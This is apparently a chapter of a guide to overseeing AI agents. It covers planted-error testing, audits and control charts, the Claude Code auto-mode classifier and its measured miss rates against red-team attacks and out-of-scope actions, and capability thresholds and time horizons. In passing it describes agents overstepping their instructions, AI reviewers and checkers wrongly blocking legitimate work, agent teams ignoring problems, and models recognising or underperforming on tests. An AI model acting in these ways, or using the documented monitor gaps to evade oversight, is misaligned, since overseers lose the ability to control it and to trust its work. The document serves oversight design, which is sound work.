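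Judging one person takes many planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 71% to 87% for a team that stops 80 of 100, but from about 58% to 92% for a clerk who stops 16 of 20. Buser and colleagues found that roughly 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the average screener caught less than 90% of them. Decisions with consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, need more precision, which took 159 to 324 images depending on the period. At 20 planted errors per clerk each month, the shop would need 8 to 16 months to judge one clerk that precisely, so it should use the monthly figures to judge the team.

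When software screens an agent's work before people review it, the organization should plant test errors upstream of both. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers publish the share of planted flaws that get past the combined system of AI monitors and human reviewers. If a monitor flags 90% of errors and people stop 80% of those flagged, the system catches 72%. Testing people only on flagged cases would give 80%. The proposal also covers the delays from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to the fix.

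### Random audits and the rule of three

Planted errors test only the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. A random audit, in which someone carefully re-examines a sample of approved work, can uncover other kinds. Dayos's biweekly audits of password resets are an example.

As with the first prescription renewals in Utah, a clean result still leaves room for errors. If a share p of approved refunds is wrong, the probability that a random sample of n contains no wrong ones is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is the upper end of a 95% confidence bound. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the approximation

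p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With n = 300, the bound is 1%. The shop approves 9,350 refunds a month, so a clean audit of 300 is compatible with as many as 94 wrong payments, or about €4,700. The audit therefore can't show that the shop is meeting a limit of €3,000. Clerks approve 40 wrong refunds in a normal month, and an audit of 300 would find none of them 28% of the time.

If the auditor recognises only 80% of errors, the bound rises to 1.25%. The sample must also span the whole month, because the agent's errors may all occur on one afternoon.

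Audits are a poor safeguard against rare disasters. If an agent performs 100,000 actions a month, any of which might delete something irreplaceable, a clean audit of 300 actions does not rule out 1,000 such deletions a month. Even a clean audit of 30,000 does not rule out ten, and by the time an audit finds one, the data has gone. An organisation needs to block such actions through permissions, keep backups the agent cannot reach, or review every case beforehand.

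### A control chart for drift

Catch rates vary by chance from month to month, so a manager needs a way to tell an ordinary bad month from a real decline. Factories have long used control charts for this. The shop plots its monthly catch rate against limits based on a period when the scheme was working well.

Suppose that the normal catch rate is 80% and the shop plants 100 errors a month. The standard deviation of the monthly result is

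√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04

or four percentage points. The usual control limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, here 68% and 92%. The shop might add a warning line at two standard deviations below the average, which is 72%.

If the next six results are 82%, 79%, 81%, 76%, 74% and 71%, only the last is low enough to act on, because a result below 72% would occur by chance about once in four years. A result above 92% is also worth investigating, because the clerks may have learned to recognise the planted errors. At the airport, scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

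The wider limits are slow to reveal a moderate decline. If the true catch rate drops to 70%, each month has about a 29% chance of producing a result below 68%, so the average wait for one is more than three months. A result would cross the warning line in less than two months on average. Planting more errors would shorten the wait further but would take more of the clerks' time.

### How auto mode checks an agent's actions

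Monthly figures come too late to stop a coding agent from deleting a database, but automated monitors can check each action before it happens. A well-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which is now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

As Anthropic described it at launch, auto mode allows actions that only read or search to go ahead unchecked. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because programmers can usually undo them. A classifier, itself a language model, checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

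The classifier compares each action with more than twenty rules, then with a short list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. The rules cover four kinds of action:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by switching off logging
- trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source
- bypassing review or interfering with other people's work.

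The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. Without this context, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job or file a command refers to.

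The monitor uses a fast filter to block anything doubtful, then a slower stage to reconsider whatever the filter blocked. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17% among real cases where the agent overstepped its instructions. That trade is understandable in a product that people would switch off if it interrupted them too often, but an organisation with more to lose might prefer to use the first stage alone.

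Auto mode forbids some actions even if the user asks for them. Anthropic calls these "hard denies", and they include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

After most blocks, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without a user interface, the session ends instead, because nobody is there to ask. This is a good example of a trigger, because repeated blocks suggest that the agent is confused or is trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Returning to manual approval is less reassuring, since the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most dangerous commands. But a person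 who sees a prompt after repeated blocks at least has a reason to read it.

### How much auto mode misses

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for attacks that auto mode would miss. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks came from a set Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement was not just due to memorising the test.

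Independent researchers found far more misses on a different problem, requests with a clear goal but unclear limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 such requests. A user might ask the agent to remove old files without saying whose. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. Over a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier never examined. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones.

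In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Test | Harmful or out-of-scope actions missed | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's own cases of overstepping | 17% | 0.4%, on ordinary traffic |
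| Auto mode, Apollo's attacks after the changes | 7% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues, actions examined) | 70% | 32% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 37% |
| OpenAI's Codex, ambiguous requests | 93% | 10% |
| Alibaba's Qwen Code, ambiguous requests | 80% | 31% |

The tests used very different actions, so these percentages do not contradict each other. Some are also imprecise. Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Yang and colleagues had only 24 out-of-scope actions from Claude Code, and its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three runs.

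The checkers' miss rates on ambiguous requests are high mostly because the checkers lacked the relevant rule, not because they failed to recognise danger. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful human reviewer with the same information could not have known the rule either. Replacing the checkers with stronger models did not solve the problem. The stronger Claude model appeared to miss far fewer actions, but only because it refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block. In another test, it also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, compared with 23 before the replacement.

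A sentence stating the limits did help, for example one saying that the agent may delete only Alex's files in the development environment for one named component. With it, the miss rate on those 132 actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents themselves received the sentence and restarted the tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 attempts. The researchers took the sentences from the answer key, so real users will write less complete ones. Still, writing down the limits takes little effort and improves both the agent and its monitor.

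Some errors remained even with clear limits. Codex's checker approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. Yang and colleagues conclude that a monitor's rules must specify whether low risk can ever make up for missing permission. A range of models also missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when the command identified a job only by its number, but only 4% when they could read the tool output that showed whose job it was. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool output protects against planted instructions, but it also removes evidence that can show an action is out of scope.

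### AI reviewers and long accounts of the work

AI models also review finished work, often with an account of how another model produced it. *Beyond Accuracy* tested its rival predictions about such accounts by having five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Some recommendations contained a planted error, such as a restaurant that was too expensive, and the evidence of the error was always visible.

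The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors however long the account was. But they wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations that came without an account, and 60% of those with a detailed one. In signal detection terms, the account shifted the models' criterion towards rejection without changing their sensitivity. The effect varied a lot by model. One open-weight model's rejection rate for correct work rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude models changed little.

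If those averages applied to the shop's 10,000 refunds, adding detailed accounts would stop about three more wrong refunds and block about 2,060 more sound ones. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described reduced the false alarms considerably. We can learn little about subtle errors from this experiment, because the reviewers never had to search for the evidence. A long account might still distract a reviewer from a flaw that is hard to find.

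In *RTLReviewBench*, AI models reviewing chip designs rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. An organisation that chose its AI reviewer by catch rate alone could therefore easily pick one that sends most correct work back to the people it was supposed to relieve. Asking the models for their reasoning before their verdict improved their reviews more than any other change. *RTLReviewBench* also recommends combining different models instead of asking one model several times.

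Adding agents doesn't reliably increase checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that agents working in teams on software and consulting tasks checked less than single agents did, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Letting the agents criticise each other's work didn't reliably fix this. Appointing one agent as safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinator write down the safety requirements.

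### Setting triggers

A measurement protects people only if someone is required to act on it. IMDA recommends matching the response to the risk, so that a minor alert can wait for a scheduled review while a serious one halts the agent until a person has looked into it. It also recommends reviewing the scheme whenever the model, tools, business or law changes.

The table below gives an example for the shop. Its limits are based on the shop's normal results, which should rarely cross them by chance. An audit of 300 approved refunds would find four or more errors in only about 4% of normal months. One named person is responsible for each trigger and needs the power to act without asking permission. Someone outside the refunds team is responsible for the audit, because the team's manager has a reason to hope that it finds nothing.

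| Measure | Limit | Action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on 100 planted errors a month | Below 72% | Cut the clerks' caseload and plant another 100 errors within two weeks | Refunds manager |
| The same catch rate | Below 68% | Stop the agent from proposing refunds above €50 until someone finds the cause | Head of operations |
| False alarm rate on 200 planted sound refunds a month | Above 8% | Check whether clerks have the evidence they need | Refunds manager |
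| Random audit of 300 approved refunds a month | Four or more errors | Re-examine every approval of the same kind since the last audit | Internal auditor |
| Override rate | Below 5.5% or above 7.5% in a month | Compare with the planted-error results before drawing a conclusion | Refunds manager |
| Approvals made in under ten seconds | More than 5% of one clerk's cases | Check the clerk's workload and plant more errors in that queue | Shift supervisor |
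| Flagged refund waiting for review | More than four hours | Slow the agent down until the queue clears | Shift supervisor |
| Blocks by the automated monitor | Three in a row or twenty in a session | Stop the agent until a person has read the log | Clerk on duty |
| Refund sent to an account that is not the customer's | One | Pause all payments by the agent | Head of payments |
| New model, new tool or changed returns policy | Any | Replace the planted errors, and calculate new limits | Owner of the refund system |

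## Capability tests as a trigger for changing the oversight

A capability test measures the model, so an organisation can run it before installation, whereas planted errors and audits measure the clerks and give results only once a model is already proposing refunds. If the test shows that a new model has an ability the current oversight scheme was not built for, the organisation can keep the old model while it builds a better scheme.

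### Arguing that a system is too weak to do harm

Light oversight is easiest to justify when the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a demanding version, in which an AI system must be too weak to cause a catastrophe even with every restriction removed. A smaller version works for the online shop:

1. Name a harm. The shop worries that its agent could send money that no clerk has approved.
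2. Work out how it could happen. A red team, people who look for weaknesses by thinking like an attacker, lists the possible routes. One is a payment password that somebody left in an old file.
3. Find a test task that needs the same abilities. In a copy of the shop's systems, testers hide a fake password and tell the agent to pay a customer by any means it can find.
4. Give the agent every advantage, including better prompts, more time and training on worked examples. It must still fail.
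5. Check that it will go on failing while it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.

The argument also assumes that the red team is about as good at finding routes as the agent and its users. If the agent could find a route that the red team missed, its failure on the test tasks proves little.

The shop should rely on light oversight only while the agent clearly fails the test. Even if it fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Testers can get an earlier warning by scoring each stage separately. An agent that finds the password but doesn't realise what it opens has failed the test, though the next model may well succeed.

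An inability argument applies only to the specific harm it addresses. An agent too weak to find a hidden password can still misread the returns policy, so the clerks have to continue their ordinary review.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely mainly on inability arguments, meaning arguments that a system is too weak to cause the harm in question. It expects these arguments to stop working as systems cross dangerous capability thresholds. A developer then has to show that something else prevents the harm.

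### Time horizons

The best-known general measure of an agent's ability is METR's time horizon. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and averages the time their successful attempts took. The agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

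GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours six months later. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon of a working week reported for the newest models in November is therefore much rougher than the earlier figures. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks, but its full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure".

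The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period measured, though recent growth has been faster. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

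Part of the problem is the small number of test tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have trained a model on similar work, even by accident.

### Why a 50% horizon does not set a limit on unsupervised work

An agent with a two-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a human two hours, so the horizon does not show that a company can leave the agent alone for that long. The figure also refers to human working time, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

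Higher reliability shortens the horizon drastically. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, notes that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes. METR's curve has roughly the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures imply that b is about 0.81. Extending the curve gives these values:

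| Success rate | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | About 4 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. But these rows give an idea of how far a 50% horizon is from the reliability a shop would want for payments.

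An average also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knows which of its tasks the agent reliably completes can give it more freedom on those and keep reviewing the others closely.

Horizons also vary by type of work. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. A coding score may therefore greatly overstate the ability of a refund agent that clicks through a courier's website.

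Real jobs are messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and mostly have answers that software can check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). According to Fortune (2026), even among the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

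Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this difference by comparing models' 80% horizons, estimated from general benchmark scores, with their results on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because they depend on the conversion from benchmark scores, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even if the ratios are several times too high, the difference is still large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that none of six models met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI expects of its employees.

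Finally, every failure is scored the same when a horizon is measured, so an agent that gives up and an agent that deletes a live database both score zero. How long a system may run unsupervised depends on the expected harm from its failures at the organisation's own tasks, and a rising horizon is a good reason to re-estimate that harm.

### The developers' thresholds

The largest AI developers use capability tests to decide when stronger safeguards become due. Their thresholds concern catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons:

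| Company | Abilities covered | What follows a crossing | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical and biological weapons, at two levels; sabotage by AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Planned safeguards for each threshold, and public reports on the remaining risk | February 2026: separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development as well | April 2025: reduced its scale to these two levels |
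| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Assessment and mitigation, which start at a lower "tracked" level in some areas | September 2025: sharper definitions; April 2026: added the tracked levels |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine company policies that address how often to test, including these three. Much of the published testing concerns particular models. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers one model and concludes that AI is not significantly speeding up AI research end to end, although it is automating parts of the work.

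Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Under its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that crossed a threshold needed a fixed package of safeguards, called ASL-3, before the company could deploy it. A further test had to confirm that the model did not need a stronger package. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the thresholds but replaces most of the fixed packages with a duty to argue that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic also no longer promises to meet its recommendations for the whole industry regardless of what competitors do. It reasons that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

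In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That is reasonable, but the change has a drawback. A trigger is useful because someone fixed the condition and the response before the result arrived. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so more now depends on judgement at a moment when the company has a commercial reason to go ahead.

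One of its thresholds is at least numerical. The company will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if a year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before, and if automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. An outside estimate soon came close to that threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, which extends well below and well above the threshold.

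Outsiders can't easily check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up. A pause on release does not by itself restrict the company's internal use of those models, which is where automated research would happen.

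### A threshold that OpenAI could not rule out

In August 2026, OpenAI was testing Astra, a model it had not yet released, and the results showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development, so the finding mattered long before any release. OpenAI responded because its tests no longer showed that Astra was unable to carry out a critical attack, even though they had not shown that it could. OpenAI was right to respond at that point, because an inability argument fails as soon as the inability is in doubt. A developer that waited for proof of danger would leave the lighter safeguards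 in place while it knew least about the model.

OpenAI had prepared the trigger better than the response. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level. If a company designs its safeguards only after a model crosses the threshold, the model may become more capable in the meantime.

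### How far below the limit the trigger must sit

The time needed to build a new scheme determines how early the warning has to come. Suppose a company judges its current scheme adequate for agents with a horizon of up to eight hours on its own kind of work. The horizon doubles every six months, and a stronger scheme takes three months to build. The trigger must sit at

limit × 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

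which is 8 × 2^(−3/6), or about 5.7 hours. That is 29% below the limit. An agent that reaches 5.7 hours today will reach eight hours just as the new scheme is ready.

This assumes that the company notices the crossing at once. If it tests only every three months, an agent might cross the trigger the day after a test, and the total delay becomes six months. The table adds this and two other complications:

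| Assumptions | Trigger as a share of the limit | Trigger for a limit of eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Three months to build, crossing noticed at once | 71% | 5.7 hours |
| Three months to build, tests every three months | 50% | 4.0 hours |
| The same, but ability doubles every four months | 35% | 2.8 hours |
| Doubling every six months, but the test may understate the horizon by a factor of 2.3 | 22% | 1.7 hours |

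If the agent has already passed the trigger, the company should start building the stronger scheme now.

The formula assumes smooth progress, but a company's agent improves in jumps, each time the company installs a new model. Claude Opus 4.6 had about 2.4 times the horizon of a model released two and a half months earlier, whereas a six-month doubling time predicts an increase of a third. A jump of that size would take an agent from 3.9 hours, just below the four-hour trigger, to 9.4 hours, past the limit. No realistic margin protects against every such jump, so the company also has to test each new model before installing it, and its supplier must let it keep using the old version in the meantime.

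The formula also assumes that each doubling is an equally large step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks were barely easier for AI than half-hour tasks. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. The calculation is therefore more trustworthy for an eight-hour limit than for a 20-minute one, which a model could pass with very little warning.

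Google DeepMind's policy includes a margin in the form of tracked levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, explains that these levels trigger a proportionate assessment and mitigation process before a model reaches a critical level. The shop might spend its three-month delay hiring and training reviewers, but a developer may need to invent a safeguard, so its margin should be wider.

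### Objections to relying on tests

The most common objection to capability tests is that testers may fail to bring out what a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. A model might fail a task with a poor prompt or too little time but succeed with a better setup. Testers can reduce this risk by practising first. METR tries each model on a small set of separate tasks, chooses suitable supporting software, and then checks whether the model had enough computing power. But outside testers often have little time. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 and ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

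Developers also reply that they don't wait for a model to cross the threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. This leaves enough room for a small underestimate of the model's capability due to poor elicitation, but not for a large one.

New tools can invalidate even a careful test. The shop's agent may fail to use a hidden password because it cannot run code, and then become able to run code when somebody adds a tool for making spreadsheets. The remedy is to test the agent with the tools it will have, plus any that users could easily add, and to test again when the tools change.

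Saturated tests are harder to deal with because a model that passes nearly everything has shown a minimum for its ability but no maximum, and an inability argument depends on a maximum. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's ability. It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. Harder tests help for a while, but their tasks take longer to create and for people to complete, so the tests may always lag behind the models.

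Anthropic plans to rely less on a model's inability as it becomes harder to show. Its policy allows a simple argument from weak capability at first, but Anthropic later expects some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence about how the model tends to behave. This is sound in principle, but it again depends on reviewers and monitors, and the capability tests were supposed to make it matter less when they miss something.

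A model may also recognise a test or underperform on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its own assessment.

Even with better testing, the developers' thresholds would also be of limited use to ordinary users, because a model can be far below every catastrophic threshold and still judge refunds better than a shop's clerks or find a way around their approval. A company that uses AI therefore needs a few tests of its own. Some should compare the agent's ability with its reviewers', and others should check whether it can get past its restrictions.

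### When to test again

An organisation should repeat its capability tests when:

- the supplier updates the model, even if the name stays the same
- the agent gains a tool, a permission, a longer memory or more time to work
- developers change its prompts or the software around it
- it gets a new group of users, such as customers instead of staff
- it starts on a new kind of task or works with a new kind of data
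- someone finds a better way to prompt or attack the model
- an incident or near miss reveals an ability that earlier tests did not find
- a fixed period, such as three months, passes without any of these events.

The last item is needed because use can change without any obvious event, as it did when Claude Code's longest runs grew longer between model releases.

A retest doesn't have to repeat everything. If the shop's agent gains a tool for running code, testers can rerun only the tasks in which code might help. If it gains a new group of users, such as customers, the red team has to revise its list of routes before retesting, because customers may try things that staff never would.

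Each decision to accept a risk should also have an expiry date. With such a date, the UK AI Security Institute would have had to decide again whether to allow newer models the open internet access it had accepted for earlier ones.
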